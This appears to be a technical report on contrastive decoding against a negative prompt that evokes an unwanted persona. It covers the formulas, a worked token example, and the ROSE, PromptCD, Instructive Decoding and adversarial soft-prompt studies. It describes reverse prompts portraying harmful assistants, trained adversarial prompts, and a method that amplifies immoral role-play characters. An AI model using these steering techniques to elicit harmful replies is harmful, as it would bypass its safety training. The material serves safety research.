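# How the wording of the negative prompt affects decoding against an unwanted character

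## How decoding against an unwanted character works

Persona-contrast decoding chooses each word of a language model's reply by comparing two sets of scores from the same model. One set comes from an ordinary prompt, and the other comes from a prompt that evokes an unwanted character, such as a dishonest or reckless assistant. The method lowers the scores of words that the second prompt makes more likely. It requires no retraining because it works while the model is producing text. Most published versions aim for safer or less abusive replies, but researchers have also used the same arithmetic to keep a model in an assigned role and to shorten its reasoning.

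The technique combines negative prompting and contrastive decoding. Users of image generators have long written "negative prompts" that list what a picture should not contain, and *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) applied the practice to text. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, defines contrastive decoding as a search for the next token that maximises a weighted difference between two sets of scores. The second set can come from a separate model, such as the "anti-expert" in DExperts, an earlier method against toxic language. A prompt is much easier to make than a model, but a few sentences of text must then replace the anti-expert, and researchers disagree about how much their wording matters.

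So far the method is used mainly in research. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that guidance of this kind is not widely used in the software that runs language models. One likely reason is the amount of computation, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, put at about double that of ordinary decoding. They could also test only models that expose their raw scores.

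### Two runs of one model

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. If z(i) is the logit of token i, then

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where the sum runs over all tokens j.

Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. The program then takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling), adds it to the text and repeats. In sampling, the program can first divide all the logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them less even, but neither changes their order.

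The logits depend on the text that precedes the reply. In chat models, this text usually begins with a system prompt, which Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe as instructions that apply throughout a conversation and override conflicting instructions in later messages. The model learns this precedence in training and sometimes fails to follow it.

In *PromptCD*, Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026) show that a prompt can shift a model's scores without changing its answer. They gave Llama-2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, a false statement that the official language of France is English, along with a prompt that encouraged it to answer from the statement. They then asked for the official language of a Frenchman's country. Without the prompt, "French" had a logit of 19.27 and "English" had 12.21. With the prompt, the logits were 17.58 and 17.06. The prompt narrowed the gap from 7.06 to 0.52, but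 greedy decoding still produced "French". Contrastive decoding addresses this by moving the scores further in the direction the prompt moved them.

At every step, the program runs the model twice on the same user request and the same reply so far. One run starts with the positive prompt, often a system prompt calling for safe and helpful answers, and produces logits s. The other starts with the negative prompt and produces logits n. The program combines the logits, chooses a single token and adds it to both texts. Bi and colleagues point out that the two texts would otherwise soon diverge, making the subtraction meaningless.

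Because the runs are kept in step, once the combined scores have selected "Sorry", the run under the negative prompt has to continue a reply that opens with an apology, even if its prompt describes a reckless character. A wording that strongly affects the first token may therefore have a weaker or different effect on the tenth.

### Three formulas

The earliest of the three formulas works on probabilities. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, computed for each candidate token w

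Δ(w) = p(w under the ordinary input) − p(w under the negative prompt).

A negative Δ means the negative prompt has made the token more likely, so the method multiplies the token's ordinary probability by exp(λΔ). All other tokens keep a factor of 1, and the method then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The constant λ sets the severity of the penalty; the values tested on GPT-2 were 10, 50 and 100. The method lowers the probabilities of suspect tokens rather than setting them to zero, because a single correct word with zero probability makes perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, infinite. For a similar numerical reason, Schick and colleagues did not let the factor fall below 0.01. With several negative prompts, the method uses the lowest Δ, so one prompt is enough to penalise a word.

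Reverse-prompt decoding, which Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, introduced for chat models, subtracts logits instead:

final logits = s − αn.

The contrast strength α sets how heavily the negative prompt counts. Their defaults are 0.5 for written replies and 0.7 for multiple-choice questions.

The third form starts from the positive-prompt logits and adds a multiple of the difference:

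final logits = s + β(s − n).

Dong and colleagues use this version but write α where this report writes β. Sanchez and colleagues also use it, with a strength γ equal to 1 + β.

The last two formulas look like different methods, but a line of algebra connects them:

s − αn = (1 − α)[s + (α/(1 − α))(s − n)].

For any α below 1, the bracket is the third formula with β = α/(1 − α). The factor (1 − α) in front shrinks all the logits by the same proportion, which has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 1/(1 − α). At α = 0.5, β is 1 and the temperature is 2. Greedy decoding doesn't depend on temperature, so it always chooses the same token with either formula.

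This makes settings comparable across papers, and strengths that appear quite different fall within a fairly narrow range. The defaults of Zhong and colleagues correspond to β = 1 and β of about 2.3. Dong and colleagues ran their main tests at β = 1 and β = 2, and advise starting between 0.5 and 1. In the human preference study of Sanchez and colleagues, the clearest gain in following the system prompt came at γ = 3, or β = 2.

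The leftover temperature matters when replies are sampled. If the negative prompt is identical to the positive one, then n = s. The third formula then returns s unchanged, while the second returns (1 − α)s, which keeps the order of the tokens but evens out their probabilities. The subtraction alone can therefore change a sampled reply, even with no contrast between characters. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), which contrasts a strong model with a weak one, writes its formula as (1 + β)s − βn to separate the strength of the contrast from the sampling temperature.

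The equivalence ends at α = 1, where the combined score is just s − n. Above that value, tokens that both runs score equally receive (1 − α)s, a negative multiple of their original score, so their ranking reverses. Zhong and colleagues saw performance drop at α = 1.1 and attributed the drop to disturbed logits for normal tokens, which is consistent with the algebra.

Some versions, including the one by Bi and colleagues, subtract log probabilities, while others subtract logits. Both give the same result because a log probability is the logit minus a constant that all tokens share at that step, and softmax cancels the constant.

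### What a change of wording does

Suppose a developer replaces one negative prompt with another, and the logits under it change from n to n′. Since s stays the same, the final logits change by

−α(n′ − n).

The third formula multiplies the difference by −β. The wording of the negative prompt affects the result only through this difference, so changing a single word matters if it changes the logits, while very different prompts are interchangeable if they produce the same logits.

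An invented example shows how much the wording of the negative prompt can affect the result. A user has made a harmful request, and the model has three possible first tokens: "Sorry", which opens a refusal, "Sure", which opens a harmful answer, and "Well", which could lead either way. Under the positive prompt their logits are 2.0, 2.4 and 1.0, so "Sure" is the most likely. The table gives the outcome of s − αn with α = 0.5 for three wordings of the negative prompt. Each cell lists the tokens in the order Sorry, Sure, Well, with percentages rounded.

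| Negative prompt | Its logits | Final logits | Final probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary decoding) | – | 2.0, 2.4, 1.0 | 35%, 52%, 13% |
| Wording A, which evokes the character | 0.0, 3.0, 1.0 | 2.0, 0.9, 0.5 | 64%, 21%, 14% |
| Wording B, which evokes only a casual tone | 1.6, 2.0, 3.0 | 1.2, 1.4, −0.5 | 42%, 51%, 8% |
| Wording C, under which the model refuses the part | 4.0, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.0, 2.15, 0.5 | 9%, 76%, 15% |

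Wording A works as intended. The reckless character would very probably say "Sure", so that token loses 1.5 points while "Sorry" loses none. Wording B produces a chatty voice that often begins with "Well". The subtraction makes the reply less chatty, but the harmful answer still scores highest. With wording C, the model refuses the instruction to be dishonest or dangerous. Subtracting those scores removes the refusal from the reply, making it less safe than it would be with no contrast.

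"Sure" leads "Sorry" by 0.4 under the positive prompt, and it loses that lead only if α times its lead under the negative prompt exceeds 0.4. At α = 0.5, the lead under the negative prompt must therefore exceed 0.8. It is 3.0 for wording A, 0.4 for B and −3.5 for C, so only A puts "Sorry" ahead. Rewriting A to reduce the lead from 3.0 to 1.0 would not change the greedy choice, but reducing it further to 0.7 would reverse it. A change in wording can therefore shift the lead a lot without affecting the greedy choice, while a small shift near the threshold can reverse it.

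Self-debiasing makes the same tokens most likely on these numbers. With λ = 10 and the floor of 0.01, "Sorry" gets 70% under wording A, and "Sure" gets 60% under B and 80% under C. The methods differ on rare tokens. If a negative prompt raises a token's probability from 0.1% to 1%, Δ is only −0.009, and self-debiasing at λ = 10 cuts the token's weight by about 9%. The third formula depends on the ratio of the two probabilities and, at β = 1, cuts the token's weight tenfold relative to a token with the same probability under both prompts.

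Because the method relies on ratios, a nonsensical token can gain from being especially unlikely under the negative prompt. Suppose the example also included a stray token with a logit of −3.0 under the positive prompt and −12.0 under wording A. Its final logit would be 3.0, higher than that of "Sorry", even though its ordinary probability is about 0.2%. To prevent this, Bi and colleagues use a plausibility cut-off, which keeps only tokens whose probability under the positive prompt is at least a set fraction of the top token's. Mu and colleagues set the fraction at 0.1, which would exclude the stray token and keep the other three. The pseudo-code of Zhong and colleagues has no cut-off, so a prompt that works in one system may behave differently in another.

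As wording B suggests, subtraction does not separate character from anything else a prompt shifts, so tone, topic and format also go into n. Sanchez and colleagues used this deliberately. Their negative prompt was a chatbot's default instruction to write "an appropriate response", and their positive prompt was the same instruction with "a sad response" in its place. Because the two texts were otherwise identical, the contrast emphasised sadness. In another demonstration, which involved no persona, they contrasted the sentence "The dragon flew over Paris, France" with an empty prompt. This shifted the topic, favouring words about dragons and cathedrals and pushing down "Queensland" and the year 1913.

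*DoubtLess* (2026) is a cleaner test of style alone. It runs a small model under a "brief" and a "verbose" prompt and uses the difference to adjust the scores of a much larger model. This shortened the larger model's reasoning by 31%. Assigning the same adjustment values to randomly chosen tokens changed the length by only 1%, so the shortening came from the direction of the contrast, which was purely one of length. A negative prompt for a long-winded villain could shorten replies in the same way.

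Whatever the two prompts share tends to cancel, so making them differ only in one trait should focus the contrast on that trait. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) uses this approach for the opposite purpose, to make models more convincing as immoral fictional characters. Ordinary contrast amplified the entire persona, so the paper's negative prompt used the same character profile with the immoral fields removed. This was meant to amplify the immorality and leave the character's other traits mostly unchanged.

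### Forms of negative prompt

The oldest form is the attribute description, which characterises the text rather than its author. Schick and colleagues placed sentences such as "The following text contains a threat" before the input, and also tried bare keywords like "violent". They described the bad text instead of forbidding it because language models of the time handled negation poorly, and because even a passage introduced as "not racist" is likely to have something to do with racism.

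Role-play framing tells the model who it is, which suits chat models with system prompts. Zhong and colleagues' main reverse prompt describes a flattering, unhelpful, disrespectful and dishonest assistant that cannot disobey a command. They also made a version that keeps most of the original system prompt but replaces its key words with their opposites. This version shares far more text with the positive prompt, so the subtraction should pick up fewer differences unrelated to character. The role can also be benign. To keep specialised chatbots on topic, Dong and colleagues contrasted against an "overly helpful assistant" that answers every question. Bi and colleagues sometimes use no role and instruct the model to do the unwanted thing, such as ignoring a supplied document and answering from memory.

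Other negative prompts contain no unwanted character. The null prompt is simply no system prompt; Zhong and colleagues used it for comparison, and Mu and colleagues used it as a method in its own right. A default prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" represents the model's usual manner. A placebo prompt has no relevant content and is used to show what subtraction does by itself. Zhong and colleagues made their placebo by replacing the words of the system prompt with random ones, which produced a description of a polka-dotted, pineapple-scented juggler. This character is irrelevant to safety but has a distinctive voice, so the placebo is not a perfectly neutral control.

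Finally, a negative prompt doesn't have to be made of words. *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (2024) trains two soft prompts, which are lists of vectors fed to the model in place of the vectors for words. Training pushes one towards refusals and the other towards harmful answers. It takes a few minutes on a single graphics processor.

### Three views of the wording

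Most direct tests of wording date from 2021 to 2024 and used small models of that period, such as GPT-2 and Alpaca. These tests and later work have produced three views.

There are three views of how the negative prompt's wording affects decoding. The first is that exact wording matters little as long as the prompt clearly evokes the character. This view rests largely on Zhong and colleagues' finding that eight rewrites of their reverse prompt scored similarly. The second is that the prompt should evoke the character as strongly as possible, because the prompts that did the most damage when used alone also brought the largest gains when subtracted. Trained soft prompts are based on this reasoning. The third is that much of the gain does not come from the character, because null and random-word prompts also beat ordinary decoding in some tests.

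## The view that exact wording matters little

The first view is appealing because a developer can write one negative prompt in a few minutes and never revise it if any fluent description of a bad assistant will do. Zhong and colleagues hold roughly this position. They say such a prompt takes little time to write and does not need repeated tuning by experts.

The arithmetic gives some support to this view. Two paraphrases that assign the model the same role should produce similar logits, and greedy decoding can choose the same tokens despite the remaining differences, as in the earlier invented example. A prompt that clearly evokes the character should therefore work even if it is clumsily phrased.

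### ROSE and the eight rewrites

Most of the direct evidence comes from Zhong and colleagues' tests of their method, ROSE (reverse prompt contrastive decoding). They tested ten models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, from the Alpaca, Vicuna, Chinese-Alpaca, InternLM and Qwen families, and gave them all the same positive prompt, taken from Llama 2.

Two of the six safety benchmarks are multiple-choice. SafetyBench has 11,435 questions in Chinese and English, and CValues, a Chinese benchmark, supplied 1,712 questions about responsible behaviour. The other four (DangerousQA, HarmfulQA, XSTest and Do-Not-Answer) contain harmful requests, which the model answers in free text. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) judged these answers. In a check on Alpaca-7B's answers to DangerousQA, GPT-4 and human raters reached similar verdicts.

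The table gives the main results for the two Alpaca models as percentages. DangerousQA and HarmfulQA results are harmless rates, XSTest results are rates of refusing unsafe requests, and CValues results are accuracy.

| Benchmark | Alpaca-7B, ordinary | Alpaca-7B, ROSE | Alpaca-13B, ordinary | Alpaca-13B, ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DangerousQA | 69.0 | 76.5 | 71.5 | 85.0 |
| HarmfulQA | 66.7 | 75.5 | 60.3 | 74.3 |
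| XSTest | 76.5 | 88.0 | 74.5 | 85.5 |
| CValues | 68.8 | 72.5 | 83.2 | 85.3 |

Gains on multiple-choice questions were smaller, averaging about one point on SafetyBench and ranging from 0.06 to 3.85 points across five 7B models on CValues. General ability did not suffer, as Alpaca-7B's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, went from 47.7% to 47.9%.

Zhong and colleagues compared four kinds of negative prompt on Alpaca-7B. The two that describe a bad assistant, the main prompt (which the paper calls manual) and the version with reversed key words, scored almost the same. On CValues, the manual prompt reached 72.49% and the reversed one 72.14%, a difference of six questions out of 1,712. On SafetyBench, they were 0.6 points apart in Chinese and 0.5 in English. This is good evidence for the first view because the two prompts differ in length and structure, not only in synonyms. However, the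 random-word and null prompts also came close on CValues, and the third view builds on that result.

To test robustness, Zhong and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rewrite the manual prompt in eight ways, then ran each version on Vicuna-7B with the CValues questions. All eight beat ordinary decoding, and their scores stayed within a narrow range. They conclude that ROSE is not very sensitive to how the manual prompt is designed.

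The paper charts the eight scores but does not state their spread, which matters because the whole gain was small. With the original manual prompt, Vicuna-7B rose from 64.89% to 67.82%, or about 50 questions. If the best and worst rewrites were only one point apart, that would be 17 questions, a third of the gain. A score near 68% on a test of this size also has a standard error of about 1.1 points, although comparing prompts on the same questions removes some of that noise. The range of scores can therefore be "narrow" even if the gain varies considerably between rewrites. An appendix also gives Vicuna-7B's baseline as 80.37% instead of 64.89%. This is probably a copying error, because Chinese-Alpaca-7B has the same score in the main results.

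### Templates for recognising toxic text

Schick and colleagues had varied prompts more widely in 2021, but in a different task. In this task, which they call self-diagnosis, a model classifies a text by whether it has an unwanted attribute, such as a threat or profanity. For threats, the prompt is the text in quotation marks, followed by "Question: Does the above text contain a threat?" and then "Answer:". The program then compares the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No".

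For each of six attributes, the researchers used 20,000 texts: the 10,000 most likely and the 10,000 least likely to show the attribute, according to the automatic toxicity scorer Perspective API. With the standard template, the smallest GPT-2 model did no better than chance. The largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 72.7% accuracy, and an 11-billion-parameter T5 model averaged 87.3%. The researchers then changed one part of the template at a time.

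| Change | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| "yes"/"no" or "true"/"false" as answers | Similar; the original was slightly better in larger models |
| No quotation marks around the text | Slight drop |
| No "Question:" and "Answer:" labels | Severe drop in almost all models |
| Selected words replaced | Little change overall, with a few slight gains |
| Different descriptions of toxicity | Depended on the model |

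Changing the description of toxicity is the closest thing here to rewording a negative prompt. Replacing "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language" with "offensive, abusive or hateful language" helped the smaller models and hurt both T5 models. With just "toxic language", the smaller models did no better than chance, apparently because they had not learned what the word means. The largest GPT-2 scored about the same with every description. Schick and colleagues conclude that larger models are somewhat robust to changes in the template, but that even they can do worse when the change depends on understanding a word.

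These results measure how well a model recognises toxic text, not how it decodes. They are relevant because a model that does not associate the word "toxic" with such text is unlikely to favour toxic words when a negative prompt contains it. Schick and colleagues' decoding method uses a different template, with no "Question:" or "Answer:" labels, so the most damaging change has no direct equivalent there. The results still suggest that format should be considered separately from vocabulary. In a chat model, format includes whether the negative prompt is in the system prompt or the user's message, and paraphrasing with ChatGPT does not change that.

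### PromptCD and other recent work

PromptCD, which Bi and colleagues published in February 2026, also supports this view. It uses plainly worded pairs of prompts for several unrelated aims. One pair contrasts an instruction to answer from memory with a request to answer faithfully from the supplied document. Other pairs target honesty and harmlessness.

Bi and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They tested harmlessness with SafeEdit, which wraps harmful requests in adversarial text, and a trained classifier judged whether each reply was safe. One of their honesty tests was FActScore, which checks individual claims in free text. The table gives both scores as percentages.

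| Model | Safe replies, ordinary | Safe replies, PromptCD | FActScore, ordinary | FActScore, PromptCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 40.6 | 96.7 | 33.2 | 36.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.2 | 95.3 | 34.2 | 44.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 9.9 | 38.7 | 44.5 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.6 | 76.0 | 29.6 | 34.3 |

These are large safety gains for prompts that look like ordinary instructions. But PromptCD doesn't test alternative wordings, so it is unknown how much a paraphrase would change the results. Bi and colleagues varied the contrast strength, the plausibility cut-off and, for image tasks, the layers of the model they used. Without the cut-off, the share of Llama-2-7B's answers containing either the document's answer or the remembered one fell from 77.8% to 30.7%.

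The negative prompt's contribution to the safety gains is also unclear, because the safety tests compare PromptCD with the unmodified model and not with the positive prompt alone. The document-based tests do include prompt-only baselines. In one of them, a well-chosen prompt alone raised Llama-2-7B-chat's rate of answering from the document from 43.4% to 74.6%, and PromptCD reached only 76.0%. Contrast had a larger effect on answers from memory, which fell from 15.4% with the prompt alone to 6.4%. If the harmlessness gains also came mostly from the positive prompt, much of the improvement would remain even with a poor negative prompt.

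The eight-rewrite test seems to have no direct successor on newer chat models, and the nearest recent equivalent is in image generation. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) replaced its handwritten negative prompt with eight keywords about nudity and sexuality generated by the chatbot Grok. Its method still outperformed competing methods on two sets of adversarial prompts, although one competing method blocked more images on a third. This is mildly encouraging, but a method's ranking can stay the same even if every method gets worse.

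Other studies changed the content of the negative prompt rather than its wording, so they don't test paraphrases. Mu and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), either deleted the rules they wanted the model to follow or dropped the system prompt entirely. *Enhancing Input-Label Mapping in In-Context Learning with Contrastive Decoding* (2025) contrasts correct worked examples with altered ones and describes the choice of altered examples as important to performance, which is a reason to doubt that any vaguely negative prompt will work.

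*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) partly supports this view. It tested models that describe images by putting role prefixes such as "You are a confused object detector" before the instruction. Negative prefixes made the models name more objects that were not in the picture. Positive prefixes, meant to make the models more confident, had the same effect to a lesser extent. This suggests that part of the effect came from disturbing the instruction rather than from the role.

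### How far the evidence reaches

The main weakness of the eight-rewrite test is that all eight prompts are rewrites of the same original. A paraphrase would normally keep the original's list of faults, instruction to obey, role-play framing and much of its tone. The paper does not print the rewrites, so readers cannot check how much they differ from the original. An attribute description, or a courteous character who misleads people quietly, would be a more demanding test. The result supports the claim that synonyms and sentence order matter little once someone has found a prompt that works. It is much weaker evidence that two developers writing their own prompts from scratch would get similar results. Zhong and colleagues' finding that more harmful prompts bring larger gains, which is the basis of the second view, also implies that some wordings are better than others.

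Even close paraphrases of a prompt can matter when a model plays a role and no negative prompt is subtracted. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) had models act as participants in psychology experiments under three equivalent prompts, which opened with phrases such as "Imagine you are a person" and "You have been recruited". The wording moved the benchmark's score by up to 13.3 percentage points. Changing the design of the simulated participant moved it further in every comparison, so content mattered more than phrasing.

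The choice of benchmark is just as serious a problem, because a multiple-choice answer depends on a single decision between option letters. If one negative prompt evokes a chatty villain and another a formal one, the difference may shift the scores of "A" and "B" equally and leave the answer unchanged. In a free reply, the same difference affects word choice at every step.

Zhong and colleagues' results show that CValues scores change little even when a model's character changes completely. When Alpaca-7B answered under the manual negative prompt alone, its harmless rate on DangerousQA fell from 69% to 24%, but its accuracy on CValues fell only from 68.8% to 64.1%. For Alpaca-13B, the drops were 53.5 points on DangerousQA and 2.4 points on CValues. CValues is therefore a poor way to detect differences between eight versions of the same character. Running the rewrites on DangerousQA would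 have been more informative, and with only 200 questions it would have taken little compute.

Wang and colleagues' study has the same gap. Its main scores come from benchmarks with short, checkable answers, and it assesses free descriptions only through case studies, because no established measure for them existed.

Small changes to an ordinary prompt can affect free-text replies. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures how far models' invented creatures depart from familiar ones, tested five rewordings of its prompt that changed the verb and the terms for the creature and its planet. Mistral Large 4's average score was 5.16 with the original wording and between 5.27 and 7.97 with the others. It was the most sensitive model tested, and each model gave only ten replies per wording, so some of the spread may be chance. Subtraction could dampen or amplify such effects, depending on whether they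 alter the tokens that determine the reply.

A safety score can also miss side effects that vary with wording. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) tested ROSE on newer models trained for role-play, including Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Decoding methods of this kind kept the models very safe but reduced their ability to stay in character too much. Two negative prompts could block the same harmful replies and get the same CValues score, but differ in how much they reduce that ability.

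Finally, similar scores across wordings would not prove that every wording had evoked the character. Scores would also be similar if the gain had little to do with what the negative prompt describes. In image-language models, *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) replaced the contrast with random noise of matching size and found no loss of performance.

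## The view that the prompt should evoke the character as strongly as possible

If a negative prompt barely changes the model's scores, subtraction has little effect. The correction grows as the scores from the two runs differ more. Dong and colleagues call the difference s − n a "persona delta", a direction that leads away from the unwanted behaviour. On this view, a weak description of a bad assistant limits the method's effect, and a developer should look for the wording that makes the model behave worst.

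If this view is right, a prompt that does more harm when the model answers under it directly should also bring a larger gain when its scores are subtracted.

### Full descriptions and keywords

In the oldest relevant comparison, Schick and colleagues gave GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, 1,225 prompts known to lead many models to produce highly toxic text. The model continued each prompt for 20 tokens, and Perspective API scored the continuations for the same six attributes as in the self-diagnosis tests. A continuation counted as showing an attribute if its probability was 50% or higher.

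One set of negative prompts described each attribute in a full sentence, for example as "very hateful, aggressive, disrespectful language". The other was eight keywords in parentheses, including "rude", "racist" and "violent". The method applied all the prompts in a set at once. The table gives the average rate across the six attributes and perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better.

| Negative prompts | λ | Undesired text | Perplexity |
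|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| Full descriptions | 10 | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| Full descriptions | 50 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Full descriptions | 100 | 17.6% | 21.4 |
| Keywords | 100 | 22.3% | 19.5 |

Schick and colleagues tested whether keywords would be easier for the model to process than descriptions, but the descriptions worked better. At λ = 50, they reduced undesired text by 1.5 points more than keywords did at λ = 100, with slightly lower perplexity. With both at λ = 100, the lead grew to 4.7 points, but the descriptions also disturbed ordinary text more, so 1.5 points is a fairer estimate of the benefit of better wording. Raising λ from 10 to 100 made a much larger difference, 11.2 points.

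Even that small lead may not come from evoking the character more vividly, because the descriptions follow Perspective API's own definitions almost word for word, and Perspective API also judged the results. The keywords match the six attributes less closely, and none of them refers to profanity. The comparison is cleaner for sexually explicit text, since both sets contain the phrase "sexually explicit". At λ = 100, the keywords left 20.4% of texts sexually explicit and the descriptions left 17.8%. This suggests that a full sentence helps even when both prompts use the same phrase, although the other prompts in each set could also have contributed.

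### Prompts that do more harm alone

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Instructive Decoding*, tested the prediction more directly, on ordinary tasks instead of safety. Their method subtracts the logits that a model produces under a spoiled version of its instruction, usually with α = 0.3. The milder versions shuffle the instruction and drop some of its words, replace it with a random word, or leave it out. The most extreme version, called "opposite", reads: "Always respond with the opposite of what you're asked. You never get it right."

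The test covered 119 tasks that were not in the models' training data, such as rewriting a question or tagging keywords. The scores are Rouge-L, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. Three of the four models are from the Tk-Instruct family, with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The fourth, OpenSNI-7B, is a LLaMA model trained on the same collection of instructions.

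| Instruction subtracted | Tk-Large | Tk-XL | Tk-XXL | OpenSNI-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary decoding) | 41.10 | 45.36 | 46.01 | 48.05 |
| Shortened and shuffled | 41.68 | 46.37 | 46.98 | 48.46 |
| Random word | 41.77 | 46.46 | 47.26 | 49.00 |
| Left out | 41.79 | 46.35 | 47.29 | 49.04 |
| Opposite | 42.21 | 46.69 | 47.43 | 49.47 |

Kim and colleagues found that subtracting the opposite instruction brought the largest gain on all four models. This instruction also did the most harm when the model followed it. Across the spoiled instructions, the harm from following one correlated strongly with the gain from subtracting it.

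The opposite instruction led only slightly, however. Depending on the model, the best of the milder versions achieved 62% to 90% of its gain. In other settings, leaving the instruction out worked better. On a second dataset, the opposite instruction raised Tk-Large's score only from 43.25 to 43.42, while omitting the instruction raised it to 44.57. When the ordinary prompt included two worked examples, Alpaca-7B's score rose from 37.06 to 37.79 with the opposite instruction and to 38.75 with none. These results don't support the paper's claim that the opposite version consistently brings the largest gains.

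Kim and colleagues think the effect depends on how well the model understands the spoiled instruction. When a very small model supplied the negative run, the opposite instruction did slightly worse than the original one, which they attribute to the small model's limited understanding of the opposite instruction. This gives the second view qualified support, since a vivid prompt helps only if the model can act on it.

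Zhong and colleagues found the same relationship in safety tests with ROSE. For various reverse prompts, they compared how much each one lowered accuracy on CValues when used alone with how much it raised accuracy when subtracted. The two were strongly correlated, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that ROSE works better when the reverse prompt draws out more undesired responses. They also tried subtracting the scores of a much weaker model, TinyLlama-1.1B, instead of using a reverse prompt. ROSE did much better on all three benchmarks in that comparison, so a negative run that is merely worse at answering does not provide the same contrast.

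### Where the pattern breaks down

The correlation comes from CValues, where changing the character has little effect on scores. Zhong and colleagues' results for their main reverse prompt allow a wider check. In the table, the drop is how many points the model loses when it answers under the reverse prompt, and the gain is how many it gains when ROSE subtracts that prompt. Headroom is 100% minus the ordinary score.

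| Model | Benchmark | Drop | Gain | Headroom | Gain as share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | DangerousQA | 45.0 | 7.5 | 31.0 | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | HarmfulQA | 29.8 | 8.8 | 33.3 | 26% |
| Alpaca-7B | XSTest | 13.5 | 11.5 | 23.5 | 49% |
| Alpaca-7B | CValues | 4.7 | 3.7 | 31.2 | 12% |
| Alpaca-13B | DangerousQA | 53.5 | 13.5 | 28.5 | 47% |
| Alpaca-13B | HarmfulQA | 33.9 | 14.0 | 39.7 | 35% |
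| Alpaca-13B | XSTest | 27.5 | 11.0 | 25.5 | 43% |
| Alpaca-13B | CValues | 2.4 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 12% |

For Alpaca-7B, a 45-point drop on DangerousQA went with a gain of only 7.5 points, while a 13.5-point drop on XSTest went with a gain of 11.5. Accounting for headroom makes this mismatch larger. A model that already gives safe answers 95% of the time can gain at most five points, but Alpaca-7B had more room to improve on DangerousQA than on XSTest, and ROSE achieved only half as large a share of the possible gain there. Alpaca-13B fits the prediction better, although its share on XSTest was again larger than the drop would suggest.

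The correlation compares different prompts on one benchmark, while the table compares different benchmarks under one prompt, so these figures don't refute the correlation. The benchmarks also measure different things, since XSTest counts refusals and DangerousQA counts harmless replies. Still, the figures show that a developer can't predict the size of the gain from a large drop.

One reason is that the drop and the gain come from different requests. Alpaca-7B answered 138 of the 200 DangerousQA questions safely under the positive prompt and 48 under the reverse prompt, so at least 90 answers changed from safe to harmful. Subtraction cannot improve the score on those 90 questions, because the ordinary answers were already safe. The net gain of 15 had to come from the 62 questions whose ordinary answers were harmful, and a more harmful character could not add to the drop on those questions.

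The result on those 62 questions depends on the margin between tokens. In the earlier invented example, wording A gave "Sure" a lead of 3.0 over "Sorry", far more than it needed to reverse their order. A more vivid prompt with a lead of 6.0 would have produced the same greedy choice. But if "Sure" had led by 2.0 under the positive prompt, the negative prompt would have needed a lead of more than 4.0, and only the more vivid prompt would have worked. Extra vividness should therefore help most when a harmful answer has a large lead under the positive prompt, and make no difference when a milder prompt is already enough.

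Kim and colleagues found that a negative prompt changed the model's top token more often than subtraction changed the output. In classification tasks, OpenSNI-7B's top token under the opposite instruction differed from its top token under the original one 60% of the time. In longer text, it differed 23% of the time, partly because both runs were continuing the same answer. Subtraction changed only about 7% of tokens in each case, mostly where the model had been unsure. They used a fairly low contrast strength of 0.3, and a higher one would presumably have changed more tokens.

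### Training the prompts instead of writing them

If the best negative prompt is the one that makes the model behave worst, a computer can search for it. *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding* (ACD), by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), trains the pair of soft prompts mentioned earlier, a "safeguarding" prompt for the positive run and an "adversarial" prompt for the negative run. A later version appeared at the 2026 AAAI conference as *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*.

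The training data consists of only 600 responses. ChatGPT wrote 100 safe and 100 unsafe instructions, and a version of Llama 2 trained without safety examples answered each one under a safe prompt, under an opposite prompt and with no system prompt. ChatGPT then labelled each response as a refusal or an acceptance.

Both soft prompts start from ordinary text. The safeguarding prompt begins as Llama 2's standard system prompt. The adversarial prompt begins as a handwritten description of a "helpless, threatful and harmful assistant" that follows every instruction. The program converts each text into vectors and adjusts only those vectors, leaving the model unchanged. For the safeguarding prompt, it minimises the sum of three losses, each averaged over the tokens of the relevant responses. Here p is the probability the model gives to the next token of the response:

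- Refusals of unsafe instructions: −log p. This makes refusals more likely.
- Acceptances of unsafe instructions: −log(1 − p). This makes harmful answers less likely.
- Responses to safe instructions: −log p. This discourages the model from refusing harmless requests.

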